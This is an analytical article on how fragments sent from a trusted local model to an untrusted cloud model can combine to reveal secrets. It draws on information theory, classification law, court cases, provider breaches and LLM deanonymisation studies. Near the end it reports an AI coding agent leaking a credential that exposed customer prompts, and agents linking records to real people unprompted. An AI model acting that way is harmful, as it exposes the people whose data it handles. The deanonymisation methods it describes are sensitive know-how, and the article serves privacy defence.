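# Aggregation leakage when sensitive tasks are split between trusted and untrusted models

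## How a task is split between a trusted and an untrusted model

Aggregation leakage is what an observer learns about a secret from several disclosures together, beyond what the most revealing one gives alone. Intelligence agencies and database designers have worried about it for decades. It now concerns any organisation that splits sensitive work between two language models. The trusted model runs on the organisation's own machines and may read everything. The untrusted model is stronger, but an outside company runs it, so it gets only the parts that look safe to send. Even if each part is safe by itself, the parts may not be safe together.

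A trusted model runs inside the data owner's own boundary and may see everything. An untrusted model runs on someone else's computers, and that party may read, keep or lose whatever arrives. "Untrusted" here concerns only confidentiality, whereas research on AI control uses it for a model that might sabotage its work on purpose. A model can be untrusted in one sense but not the other. *Ask Without Telling* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the common assumption that the cloud provider is "honest-but-curious", meaning that it follows the protocol and gives useful answers but may store everything it receives and analyse it jointly. An observer is anyone who can read what crosses the boundary, including the provider, a thief or a court. A fragment is one piece of text or data that crosses the boundary, and the protected fact is the statement that the observer must not be able to learn or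 guess with confidence.

Organisations accept this arrangement because neither model is adequate alone. Li, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *PAPILLON*, describe the choice as one between trusted but weaker models and untrusted but powerful ones. Keeping everything local gives worse answers, and so does redacting the sensitive parts and sending the rest to the remote model. For example, a remote model writing a job application email from a résumé is less helpful if the employers' names are redacted, because it can no longer use its knowledge of them. Li and colleagues therefore had the local model query the remote model on the user's behalf. The models they tested are long out of date, but the capability gap remains. Wang and colleagues (2026) start from the problem that small local models cannot reliably finish a complex planning task end to end.

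### One task from start to finish

*Controlling What You Share* (Ramírez, Birch and Titov, 2025) gives an example in which a user wants a short self-description rewritten professionally. The draft mentions a divorce, three children aged 11, 10 and 5, a basketball league, a home in Harlem and a job selling handbags wholesale. The user also supplies a privacy profile, a plain-language note on what may leave the machine. It allows the children and their ages to be shared, but not hobbies, location, work or marital status.

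The local model first writes a paraphrase that is supposed to omit the protected details. A second local step checks the paraphrase against the profile. If the check fails, the local model answers the original query and sends nothing out. If the check succeeds, the external model receives the paraphrase and returns a polished text about a parent of three in "a creative field". The local model then merges that text with the original and puts back the details about Harlem, the handbags and the basketball. A component called a sensitivity router chooses between answering locally, rewriting and sending.

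The user asked to hide a liking for the outdoors, but even in this showcase example, the paraphrase that went out says the writer enjoys "spending time outdoors". A better check on that fragment would catch the leak, because the fragment discloses the preference on its own.

Harder tasks take more than one exchange with the untrusted model. In the workflow of Wang and colleagues, the local model sends a disguised version of the problem, gets back a general solution method, and applies it to the real data locally. If that fails, it sends a follow-up question about the difficulty, so every repair adds a fragment to what the remote model has received. They therefore define privacy over the complete transcript of requests and responses. *PAPILLON* considered only single-turn queries, and its leakage score is the share of a user's listed private items that appear in the single outgoing prompt.

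*PlanTwin* (2026) reverses these roles. The cloud model plans from an abstract picture of the local environment, while the local side holds the files and credentials and carries out the plan. Cleaned-up results go back to the planner, so here too the observer collects more information as the work proceeds.

Split inference has a similar name but divides one model instead of one task. In *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026), the user's machine runs the first two and last two layers of a network, and the cloud runs the 28 or 36 in between. The two machines exchange lists of numbers, not readable text. In a split task, the remote model receives fragments of ordinary prose or data, which it must be able to interpret to be useful.

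### Aggregation and inference

The distinction between inference and aggregation, terms people often use interchangeably, comes from work on classified databases. Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues set it out in *NCSC Technical Report*, a 1996 survey for the US National Computer Security Center. An inference problem arises when users can deduce more sensitive information from less sensitive information that they are allowed to see. An aggregation problem arises when someone decides that a set of items deserves more protection than any item in it.

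Ashby and colleagues give the traditional example of aggregation, an intelligence agency's telephone book in which each entry is unclassified but the whole book is classified. The agency might be protecting its total headcount, the size of one department, or the identity of a few people with unusual skills. They argue that nobody can write a sensible rule for the collection without first knowing which. The same problem arises in their example of an invented technology company, whose employees' degrees, taken together, would reveal which critical technologies it works on. The rule itself doesn't specify whether the limit should be ten employees' degrees or those of ten per cent of the staff.

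Inference, by contrast, can succeed with a single item. Wang and colleagues imagine a public-health authority that asks a cloud model how to allocate scarce medical supplies among hospitals. Even with placeholders for every hospital name, stock level and demand figure, the request still suggests that an emergency is under way.

Ashby and colleagues call inference a vulnerability and aggregation rules a form of control, which organisations often adopt to make inference harder. In a split task, the harm to the data owner is always that the observer infers the protected fact. Accumulating fragments is one way to do this, but a cap on their number will be too strict in some cases and useless in others unless it reflects what the fragments reveal.

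### Sixty-four companies

Suppose a firm plans to buy one of 64 companies, and the protected fact is which one. The companies span four sectors, four countries and four size bands, with exactly one company in each combination. To an observer who has only the list, all 64 are equally likely to be the target. The observer's uncertainty is 6 bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds, because six such answers can distinguish 64 companies (2⁶ = 64).

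Over a week, the firm sends the untrusted model three queries: one about standard contract terms in the target's sector, one about merger filings in the target's country, and one about financing a purchase of the target's size. None of them names a company, but each alone narrows the candidates to 16 and so reveals 2 bits of information.

| What the observer has read | Companies that still fit | Bits learned |
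|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64 | 0 |
| Any one query | 16 | 2 |
| Any two queries | 4 | 4 |
| All three queries | 1 | 6 |

Suppose the firm adopts a cautious rule that no query may leave fewer than 10 candidates. All three queries pass easily, yet together they give the observer the name, even though the candidates for each query were counted correctly. The observer must have the list of companies and know that the three queries concern the same purchase, but neither assumption is far-fetched when all three arrive through one corporate account.

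*Beyond Direct Identifiers* (Li, Yu and Hirschberg, 2026) computes such a score by estimating how many people fit the traits that a query discloses. A language model guesses the size of the starting population and the share of it with each trait, and multiplying these gives a head count, k. The score is log₂(k) divided by log₂(400 million), where 400 million is a stand-in for the number of English speakers. In effect, the score is the fraction of the initial uncertainty, in bits, that remains after the query. On the same principle, each query about the 64 companies scores 4/6, or 0.67, and the three together score 0. The method is designed for traits that combine within one query, such as an occupation and a city, which together narrow the crowd even if neither identifies anyone alone. The count restarts with each query, so the score does not measure what separate queries reveal together.

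### Why the leaks do not simply add

Information theory gives the general form of the problem. Write S for the protected fact and F₁, …, Fₙ for the fragments. The mutual information I(S; F) is the average number of bits by which reading F reduces the uncertainty about S. The chain rule breaks the joint leak into steps:

I(S; F₁, …, Fₙ) = I(S; F₁) + I(S; F₂ | F₁) + … + I(S; Fₙ | F₁, …, Fₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". The total is therefore what the first fragment reveals about S, plus what the second reveals to someone who has already read the first, and so on. A check that examines each fragment alone estimates I(S; F₂) instead of I(S; F₂ | F₁) for the second fragment, so it ignores what the reader already has from the first.

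Ignoring overlap between leaks can make the estimate too high. If every shipbuilder on the list were Korean, an observer who knew the sector was shipbuilding would learn nothing more from the country. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cross-Silo De-Anonymization Under Local Differential Privacy*, study a related case in which several hospitals each publish something about the same patient. They prove that if the outputs are independent once the secret is fixed, the joint leak is at most the sum of the separate leaks, and is smaller than the sum by exactly the amount the outputs overlap. The 64 companies meet this condition with no overlap, so the joint leak is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 bits. The firm's rule failed even though the joint leak was no larger than the sum, because the rule limited the size of each leak but not the number of leaks.

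Without the independence condition, even the sum is no longer a bound. *Residual-Information Generalization Bounds Under Selective Privacy* (Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund, 2026) gives a counterexample. Let B be a secret bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and let R be a separate fair coin flip. The first fragment, F₁, is R. The second, F₂, is B if R is 0 and the opposite of B if R is 1. Each fragment alone is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever B is, so it reveals nothing about B. Someone who holds both can compare them: if they match, B is 0, and if they differ, B is 1. In symbols, I(B; F₁) and I(B; F₂) are both 0, but I(B; F₁, F₂) is 1 bit, all of it from the term I(B; F₂ | F₁).

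Noise weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. Liu and Li analyse a version in which each released bit flips with some probability. With a 10 per cent chance of flipping, their formula gives about 0.32 bits of information from the pair and none from either piece alone.

Checking fragments in pairs is not enough either. Shamir (1979) showed how to divide a secret into pieces so that any k of them determine it, while any k − 1 leave every possible value equally likely. If k is 11, a reviewer could examine every group of ten fragments without finding a leak.

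So no score computed on single fragments can bound the joint leak, however accurate the score. Both halves of the masked bit get a perfect mark. What does give a bound is to charge each new fragment for what it adds to all the earlier ones, and Zamani and colleagues show that such conditional costs do add up properly over a number of rounds fixed in advance. Actually computing them for business prose is another matter. Ashby and colleagues relay two objections that Dorothy Denning and Matthew Morgenstern raised in the 1980s against measuring inference in this way. The uncertainty that remains after a disclosure is difficult or impossible to determine, and the measure ignores how much work the deduction takes. (An encrypted message usually "reveals" its text to anybody willing to try every key.)

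Customer numbers are a close, more realistic parallel to the masked bit, which may look contrived because no firm would send a scrambled secret and its key to the same recipient. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) describes an attacker who questions several AI agents, each of which holds one harmless table. One table links customer numbers to names, another links them to purchases, and another covers insurance claims. Together, the tables reveal that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test and is probably worried about his heart. Like the coin flip, a customer number means nothing until the observer has it twice and can use it to link what the agents disclosed separately.

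Only measurement can show how often ordinary work produces fragments that combine like this, and the answer will depend on the task and on what the observer already knows. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from web searches by a company's research agent. Two searches are about the growth of a grocer's online traffic in 2020, and a later search on another topic contains the figure 15%. An observer can guess that the grocer's online traffic grew by 15%. The paper reports frequent leaks across models of different families and sizes, though on tasks designed to provoke leaks.

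## Deciding what to protect: compilation rules in classification law

To test whether fragments together reveal a secret, someone must first write down what the secret is and which combinations would reveal it. Government classifiers have been writing such rules longer than anyone else. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the country's nuclear programme, sent its staff guidance on compilations in 1958. Classifiers still disagree about whether a collection of harmless items can be secret.

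### The test in Executive Order 13526

The current US rule is section 1.7(e) of *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which governs classified national security information. Officials may classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if together they reveal "an additional association or relationship" that meets the normal standards for classification and is not already revealed by the individual items.

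The normal standards are demanding, at least on paper. An authorised official must determine that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage. The information must fall into one of eight categories, such as military plans or intelligence sources. Officials who significantly doubt the need to classify something must leave it unclassified. To classify its complete telephone book, an agency would therefore have to name the relationship that the complete book exposes and the harm that would follow, because completeness alone isn't sufficient grounds.

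Under the other test, the official checks whether any individual item reveals the association by itself. If one does, that item needs protection, and a rule about compilations is irrelevant. The definition of aggregation leakage also excludes such cases.

Executive Order 13526 is 17 years old but still in force. Michael Thomas directs the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that oversees classification. In August 2026, he wrote in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* that the order defines the rules.

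### When compiling adds something

The classification specialist Arvin Quist thought that officials should classify compilations much less often than they do. His book chapter *Classification of Compilations of Information*, which largely repeats a 1992 article, starts from the point that an adversary who can obtain the items can also compile them, in which case classifying the government's own copy of the compilation protects nothing.

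Quist builds on what classifiers call the keystone principle, a Department of Energy rule that nobody may divide classified information so that every component is unclassified. If a classified photograph is cut into puzzle pieces, at least one key piece has to stay classified, or anyone could assemble the picture. If unclassified pieces together reveal a secret, someone probably misjudged a piece, and the remedy is to protect one or more of them. The Atomic Energy Commission gave similar advice in 1959 about production and shipping records. Each record showed a trivial quantity, but enough of them revealed a significant total, so the commission wanted enough records classified that nobody could work out the total from the rest.

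This suits a split task well because the data owner controls what it sends to the provider but has little control over what the provider does with it afterwards. Classifying the assembled set as secret doesn't help once every piece is in the provider's logs, so the owner has to withhold at least one piece.

One of Quist's supporting arguments is wrong, though. He reasons that an unclassified item causes zero damage by definition, so any number of them also cause zero damage. The masked bit is a counterexample, because its two fragments reveal nothing separately but reveal the whole secret when combined. The keystone principle still holds because it is an instruction for dividing a secret and doesn't depend on harmless pieces staying harmless. Quist's advice on judging a single item also largely corrects the error. He tells classifiers to assume that whoever receives the item is an expert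 in the field and knows all the related information already released. In information-theoretic terms, they should judge the item by what it adds to everything released before it.

Quist makes an exception for compilations to which the compiler has added "substantive value". A clerk who turns an unordered file of residents into an alphabetical directory adds no such value, but an expert who picks out the reliable measurements from many published ones does, because the selection is new information that an adversary could not get by collecting the same items. The compilation is secret if the added information is secret on its own or becomes secret when combined with the rest.

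The information that a compilation adds can be slight. In *Halperin v. National Security Council* (1978), a requester asked for the unclassified titles of memoranda that the council had produced since January 1969. Officials argued that a foreign analyst could use the council's chronological list to work out which issues worried the United States and how the government reacted to events. The court let the council withhold the list but left room for a later request for the titles in scrambled order. A company can make the same kind of disclosure in a prompt. The names of five suppliers may all be public, but a request to compare "our five critical suppliers" also reveals that the company considers them critical.

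Quist also considered the effort of compiling as a ground for secrecy, but rejected it for compilations that take labour but no expertise, partly because trade secret law and the majority view in copyright law give no weight to such labour. The argument for secrecy was that an adversary would otherwise have to repeat years of work, and the declassification of Manhattan Project research offered a benchmark of 15 person-years. Effort is an even weaker defence against a model provider, which receives the fragments already gathered under one account.

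### What over-classifying costs

Protecting too much also causes problems. Secure handling is expensive, and Quist adds that a classification system loses credibility when its users see secrecy markings on information that obviously can't be protected. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reports on an October 2026 memo in which Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg blamed incorrect classifications for slowing innovation and trapping vital data. Feinberg ordered a small trial, within six months, of AI-aided classification tools that the Air Force had developed. Faster declassification risks protecting too little, and Lawrence also describes the concern that adversaries could piece together sensitive information from separately declassified items. In a split task, over-protection makes the answer worse because the weaker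 local model has to do the work.

Vague rules tend to produce both errors. Quist cites guidance under which individual inventory reports of communications security equipment were unclassified but a "substantially complete" list was classified, which could mean 75 per cent of the equipment or 99. In a similar example from 1982, the location of one missile silo is unclassified and the locations of all 500 are classified, which leaves open the status of 23 silos, or 498. Whoever applies such a rule has to invent a number, and so makes a decision that only an authorised official is supposed to make. If the written policy for a sensitivity router contains no threshold, the router will still in effect apply one, set by accident when somebody tuned it.

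### The mosaic theory in court

American lawyers call the argument from aggregation the mosaic theory. It usually comes up when the government wants to withhold information that looks harmless, often from someone who has requested records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA).

*United States v. Marchetti* (1972) contains an early statement of it. Victor Marchetti, a former CIA officer, wanted to write about the agency. A federal appeals court upheld an order requiring him to submit manuscripts for review, but allowed the CIA to block only classified information that was not already public. The judges also explained why courts should be reluctant to review classification decisions. In a passage Quist quotes, they wrote that an outsider may dismiss an item whose importance is plain to someone with "a broad view of the scene".

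In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), opponents of the Vietnam War sued over government surveillance of their communications. The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, accepted that the government could refuse to confirm or deny whether the National Security Agency had intercepted particular people's messages. A foreign government could use such confirmations and denials to infer where the agency was looking, even if each one might seem harmless. The court compared intelligence work to fitting thousands of innocuous pieces into a mosaic.

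*Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982) comes closest to the problem of split queries. A reporter asked for the readiness ratings of all 168 major US combat units when an Army regulation expressly treated any single unit's ratings as unclassified. The trial judge ordered their release, noting that different people could get the whole set by each asking about one unit. The Army replied that it would have noticed such an attempt very early. The D.C. Circuit reversed, relying heavily on generals' sworn statements that the Army had always considered the information classified. By then the Army had also changed its regulation to make even one unit's ratings confidential, which is the remedy Quist recommends. With that change, the Army no longer needed to argue that it would notice a pattern of requests.

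In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the Supreme Court endorsed this reasoning. The requesters wanted the names of the institutions and researchers that had taken part in MKULTRA, a CIA research programme on controlling human behaviour. The Court ruled that the agency could withhold the researchers' names as intelligence sources, and the institutions' names because someone who knew the field could often deduce the researcher from the institution. This claim is much more specific than the one in *Marchetti*, because the Court could identify which fact would reveal which other fact, and to whom.

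After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the government pressed the theory harder, and the courts split. In 2002, two appeals courts ruled on whether the government could close all deportation hearings it considered of special interest to its terrorism investigation. In both cases, officials argued that terrorists could combine small pieces of testimony to learn about the investigation. In *Detroit Free Press v. Ashcroft*, the Sixth Circuit rejected blanket closure, noting that the argument seemed able to justify closing any hearing. In *North Jersey Media Group v. Ashcroft*, the Third Circuit deferred to the same argument and allowed closure. In 2003, in *Center for National Security Studies v. Department of Justice*, the D.C. Circuit let the government withhold the names of people it had detained. The majority accepted that a full list could show terrorist groups how the investigation was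 proceeding. One of the three judges dissented, objecting that the others had deferred too readily.

The FBI had tried to study the effect directly in a test called Operation Mosaic, which its director, William Webster, described in a 1982 article. Webster explained how requesters could expose sources or investigations by combining innocuous-looking records with records released at other times or with their own knowledge. Outsiders have had trouble checking this. When the researcher Ryan Shapiro requested the FBI's files on the operation, a dispute followed over which files were relevant and which no longer existed. In *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice* (2019), the D.C. Circuit found the FBI's explanations inadequate and sent the case back, without ruling on the theory itself. Two years earlier, according to Lawfare, a trial judge in a case brought by Shapiro and others had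 let the FBI withhold internal records of its FOIA searches on a case-by-case basis, where a skilled requester could assemble them into a mosaic.

### The objection that nobody can refute it

Pozen (2005) makes the best-known criticism in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*. Pozen considers the theory "essentially valid" but argues that agencies have applied it in ways that nobody can falsify and that invite abuse and overreach. Suppose an agency tells a judge that an adversary could combine a document with others and learn something damaging. The agency has already conceded that the document is harmless by itself, so the requester would have to show that no damaging combination exists. The requester can't do this, because only the agency knows what the other pieces might be. The agency could make the same argument about any document. Pozen therefore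 wants judges to examine mosaic claims more closely than precedent requires.

According to Jaffer (2010) in *The Mosaic Theory*, hardly anyone disputes that insignificant items can become significant in combination. The idea becomes controversial when the government uses it to justify withholding a particular record or silencing a particular person.

The government's reply, essentially the one from *Marchetti*, is that a judge sees one file while the agency sees the whole field, so the judge is badly placed to decide that a piece doesn't matter. The agency also can't always explain itself in public, since naming the missing pieces may complete the picture for the adversary. This is a serious point and explains why courts defer, but it is a better reason to keep the explanation secret than to give none. An agency can describe the combination to a judge in private, and the reasoning in *Sims*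 shows that a specific account can be short.

The difficulty mostly disappears inside a company, because the person who calls a combination dangerous and the person who doubts it can both see the secret. To test the claim, they can give the fragments to a colleague and see what the colleague recovers. A manager who says only that a query "might combine with something" should have to name the other information.

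### Current rules on AI and bulk data

US agencies now have a rule on entering sensitive information into AI systems, but it covers individual items, not combinations of them. In Notice 2026-01 of March 2026, ISOO (2026) forbids agency staff to enter classified information into any AI system that is internet-enabled, connected to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or connected to an environment without the right accreditation. The ban also covers controlled unclassified information, which agencies must still safeguard. A commercial model reached over the internet clearly falls under the ban. ISOO also describes systems that take in outside information but keep what the user enters within a set boundary. It sets no lighter rule for these systems, and advises agencies to consult their security and classification staff when deciding what a system may hold.

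The notice doesn't mention compilations. An official could send twenty unclassified items to an outside model, check each against the ban, and find no violation. Section 1.7(e) still applies, so if the agency had classified that combination, the official would have assembled classified information on a forbidden system. But ISOO offers no method for noticing when an official sends the item that completes the combination.

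A different US rule does count across disclosures. In January 2025 the Justice Department published *Preventing Access to US Sensitive Personal Data and Government Related Data* (2025), which restricts transfers of Americans' data to "countries of concern" and to people or companies tied to them. The regulations are Part 202 of Title 28 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Many of the restrictions apply only to "bulk" data, and Constangy, in *What the Sensitive Data Rule means for “bulk data”*, lists the thresholds:

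| Type of data | Bulk if it covers more than |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people |
| Other molecular data, such as proteomic data | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health data | 10,000 people |
| Financial data | 10,000 people |
| Covered identifiers, such as names with Social Security numbers | 100,000 people |

Data still counts toward the "bulk" threshold if it is encrypted or stripped of names. Certain government-related data, including some precise location data, has no minimum. A sender can't avoid the threshold by splitting one large transfer into many small ones, because the definition of "bulk" in CustomsMobile's copy of § 202.205 adds up all covered transactions between the same US party and the same foreign party over the preceding 12 months.

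A policy for split tasks could use the same counting method, with a running total for each recipient over a long window. The specific limits are less suitable. They resolve the missile silo puzzle by setting a fixed number, which makes the rule easy to apply, but they measure how many people the data covers, not what someone could infer from it. A company trying to keep one executive's illness secret could reveal it in three prompts that count as only one person toward the 10,000-person limit for health data.

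### Writing the rule down

Under Executive Order 13526, agencies with classification authority put their decisions into classification guides. A senior official approves each guide personally and in writing, and other staff then apply it. A company can do the same on one page before it connects a router to anything. The firm that is secretly planning to buy one of 64 companies might write:

| Step | The firm's entry |
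|---|---|
| Name the protected fact | Which of the 64 companies the firm plans to buy |
| List the associations that would reveal it | Any two of the target's sector, country and size band, if an observer can tie them to the same purchase |
| State why | A rival could bid first, or the target's owners could raise their price |
| Set a threshold | At least 10 companies must still fit everything sent so far |

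The firm's earlier rule applied the same limit to each query separately. If the limit instead covers everything sent so far, the firm can send any one of the three questions, which leaves 16 companies, but not a second, which would leave 4. It can therefore send the question that gains most from the stronger model and answer the other two locally. If the firm could accept a threshold of 4, it could send two questions and withhold one, the minimum that the keystone principle requires. If it had declared the sector, the country and the size secret, it would have withheld all three questions from the stronger model, although withholding one or two is enough to break the combination.

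Naming the protected fact may also show that a second fact needs protection. A question about financing a purchase suggests that the firm is buying something, even if the question doesn't identify the target. If the deal's existence is also secret, it needs its own entry. A limit on combinations won't protect it, because that one question is enough to give it away.

Officials who classify information must also set a date or event at which secrecy ends, and the firm should do the same. The obvious event here is the public announcement of the deal, after which the router can stop holding questions back.

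The threshold is the weakest entry on the page because counting 16 remaining companies as safe assumes that the observer considers them equally likely. If newspapers have already named three of the 64 as takeover candidates, and only one of those is a shipbuilder, a single question about shipbuilding contracts may be enough to identify the company.

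## Establishing who sees the fragments and what they can infer

The firm's rule that at least 10 companies must still fit everything sent so far makes sense only for a particular observer. Someone who follows takeover rumours can identify the company from less information than a stranger would need, and a thief who copies one query learns less than a provider that receives all three. Before trusting any split, the data owner should find out who can read the fragments, which fragments they can link, and how well they can infer what is missing.

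### Who can read the fragments

A prompt usually passes through more companies than the customer has a contract with. An intrusion at Fireworks AI, which runs models for other businesses, exposed some chats from the note-taking app Notion (Ofonagoro, *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts*, 2026). Aggregators such as OpenRouter add another layer by accepting requests through one interface and passing them to many different hosts. Every company along the way can see the whole prompt and response, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), a summary on the news site anoni.net.

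The best evidence on what happens to prompts along these routes comes from *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026), by HD Moore, chief research officer of the security company Dragos. From July to November 2026, a Dragos team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained web links and "canary" credentials, such as working keys to empty accounts on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. These were unique to each prompt, so any use of one meant that a person or a program had read it. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026) adds that the team could match each attempted use to the exact prompt, model, router and privacy setting. The team also traced about two thousand routes that requests took, and several hundred of them passed through a system it couldn't identify.

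Dragos found attackers stealing data from three hosting providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them (Constantin, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, 2026). In the largest breach, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short windows in late October, and tested some of the stolen keys within hours. In the other two, some of the stolen requests were marked for zero data retention, which means the provider promises not to store prompts after answering them.

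The largest breach suggests that such a promise may not help. Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the attacker was copying requests as they arrived. If so, the attacker had them before any rule about storage could apply.

Other leaks required no break-in. On an open marketplace for model access, some sellers offered the lowest price, switched on request logging and collected their customers' prompts. KBY Technologies describes one person on a home connection in France who took passwords from two prompts and tried to log in with them by hand. Dragos found a router quietly forwarding some of its traffic to this marketplace, so a customer's prompts could reach one of these sellers without the customer choosing it. The operator told Dragos that the forwarding had stopped.

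The study also found providers apparently ignoring privacy settings. The systems of one Chinese AI lab, which Dragos did not name, opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models. The share was about two-thirds for requests marked as zero retention or no data collection. In one case, 24 days after Dragos sent a prompt, somebody posted its link in a workplace chat, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had shown the provider only the link's first eight characters, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy.

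OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) says the company dropped three providers and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution. An endpoint is one provider's offering of one model. The report also says the tests showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. Neither company has said whether the three dropped providers are the three breached ones. MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, then acknowledged that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests and opened some of them, including links from zero-retention requests. According to the anoni.net summary, MiniMax said it had disabled the mechanism on the routes it had confirmed and found no other sign of disclosure to third parties in the requests it checked.

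These findings don't show how common theft is, least of all at the largest providers. Dragos did not name the breached companies, so outsiders can't tell how big they are. The method also misses anyone who reads a prompt without touching the bait. An employee looking for takeover plans would have no reason to try an AWS key, so the number of readers Dragos caught is a minimum. Links can also cause overcounting, because security software may open one without any person seeing the prompt. Dragos recorded large US providers returning to open links too, which by itself doesn't show misuse. The study is strong evidence that outsiders get hold of prompts, but it didn't test whether they piece fragments together, because the bait consisted of passwords and links that are useful one at a time.

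### What ties fragments together

Linkage means attributing separate fragments to the same source, whether a person, firm or task. A source's history is all the fragments from it that one observer can link.

A provider seldom has to work out which fragments belong together, because the account, billing details and API key (a code that identifies the customer's software) already connect everything a customer sends. Saved chats and other memory the provider stores also link separate sessions. Chat software commonly resends the earlier conversation with each new message, in which case a thief who copies only the last request still gets the whole exchange.

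Other links are less certain. Three questions from one office address within an hour probably concern the same project. A shared writing style or a rare term, such as the code name of a deal, can also connect them.

Parties outside the route can sometimes connect the fragments too. The study *LeakyLM* found that consumer AI chat services frequently pass the web addresses of conversations to advertising trackers, along with cookies that can tie them to a user's identity. SC Media describes research by Lee Dryburgh into the sale of chats that free browser add-ons may have copied. The sellers replace each user's name with a made-up ID but keep the full conversations. The ID still groups one user's conversations, and the text can identify the user. With 205 searches of one such database, Dryburgh retrieved roughly 490 sensitive prompts from at least 435 users, and some of the prompts contained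 names and birth dates.

A data owner can try to break these links by spreading queries over several accounts or sending them through an anonymising proxy, which forwards many customers' requests under its own name.

| What links the fragments | With separate accounts | With an anonymising proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Account and API key | Removed, unless the accounts share billing or registration details | Hidden from the provider, but the proxy may know them |
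| Network address | Remains | Hidden from the provider, but the proxy sees it |
| Timing | Remains | Remains, unless the proxy delays requests and mixes them with other traffic |
| Provider-side memory | Removed, unless the software resends old messages | Removed only if the proxy starts a fresh session for each query |
| Writing style | Remains | Remains, unless something rewrites the text |
| Repeated rare terms | Remain | Remain, unless something removes them |

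Suppose a proxy forwards the firm's three questions together with those of 19 other buyers, each of whom also asks about one sector, one country and one size. An observer who reads the question about shipbuilding contracts can't tell which of the 20 questions about merger filings goes with it. If the countries and sizes are evenly spread among the buyers, all 16 shipbuilders remain about equally likely. But if the firm mentions "Project Heron" in all three questions, the observer can match them and identify the only company that fits.

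Hiding the firm's name is not enough either. If the firm sends all three questions from one account under a false name, the observer doesn't know who the buyer is but still learns which company is the target, and that may be all a rival bidder needs.

The proxy is also a new observer. Some designs split its job between two operators, one that sees the sender's address but only encrypted text, and another that sees the text but not the address. This works as long as the two don't combine their records. Using several model providers depends on a similar assumption, which appears to have failed in one of the cases Dragos found. Almost immediately after secrets were sent to two providers, somebody used them together from a single rented server, which suggests that an attacker had broken into both providers at once.

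### How well a reader combines weak clues

Research on whether language models can draw such inferences began with *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), which gave models the comments of real Reddit users and asked for personal attributes such as location, income and sex. A user who complains about waiting for a "hook turn", for instance, probably lives in Melbourne, where drivers turn right from the left-hand lane at some junctions. The best model, now more than three years old, was right on its first guess about 85 per cent of the time. *Beyond Memorization* estimated that the model cost about a hundredth as much as human investigators.

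Guessing attributes is easier than naming a person, but newer systems do that too. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested AI agents that combine scattered clues with other information. It used three settings:

- **Older anonymised data.** The agents worked on two well-known releases from 2006, Netflix film ratings and AOL search logs. On the Netflix data, an agent recovered 79.2 per cent of identities, compared with 56.0 per cent for a classical matching method.
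- **A controlled benchmark called InferLink.** Here the researchers varied the shared clues, the attacker's knowledge and the purpose of the task. Agents sometimes linked records to people even when the prompt asked only for an ordinary analysis of several sources.
- **Recent text-rich material.** The agents had to identify people from free text, without a fixed list of candidates to choose from.

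The InferLink result means that a provider can learn the protected fact from a split task without setting out to attack anyone. An employee might ask an agent to summarise what a customer has been working on, and the summary might include that fact.

Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) worked at a larger scale in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. Their system extracts identifying details from a pseudonymous user's posts, searches a large pool of profiles for similar ones, and has a model reason about the best candidates. They tested it by linking accounts on the forum Hacker News to LinkedIn profiles, matching users across film communities on Reddit, and splitting Reddit users' histories in two and trying to match the halves. At its best, the system found 68 per cent of the true matches, and 90 per cent of the matches it proposed were correct. The best method without a language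 model found almost none at that accuracy.

These results don't transfer directly to business prompts. The researchers knew the right answers because the Hacker News users in the test had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. Those users may have been less careful than people who want to stay hidden. A Reddit history may also contain hundreds of posts, whereas a split task might produce ten carefully worded paragraphs. Identifying a person also differs from identifying a takeover target, although both involve narrowing a list with clues that prove little separately. The studies rule out the assumption that nobody would bother to piece the clues together, because a model can now do the tedious part cheaply and for many people at once.

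The data owner has another disadvantage that these studies don't measure. It split the task because the outside model is stronger than its own, so the provider could analyse the fragments with a stronger model than the one that approved them.

### Why stored fragments become riskier

A fragment that nobody can exploit today may be exploitable in two years, because the observer can reread it with a stronger model and with whatever has become public since. A secret may be protected for a while because it takes a lot of work to deduce, but that protection weakens as models improve. In a reconstruction test, an attacker gets only the fragments and tries to recover the secret, so the result applies only to the model used and the date of the test.

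Stored copies also end up in places the customer doesn't know about. In *Security event* (2026), Together AI told customers that an incident had involved some of their prompts from June and July. Faisal reports in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (2026) that the company had collected samples for routine software testing and kept them in a private repository. One of its AI coding agents then published a credential that gave access to the repository, and an intruder downloaded the samples. Together AI disclosed the incident on November 21, more than four months after most of the prompts were sent.

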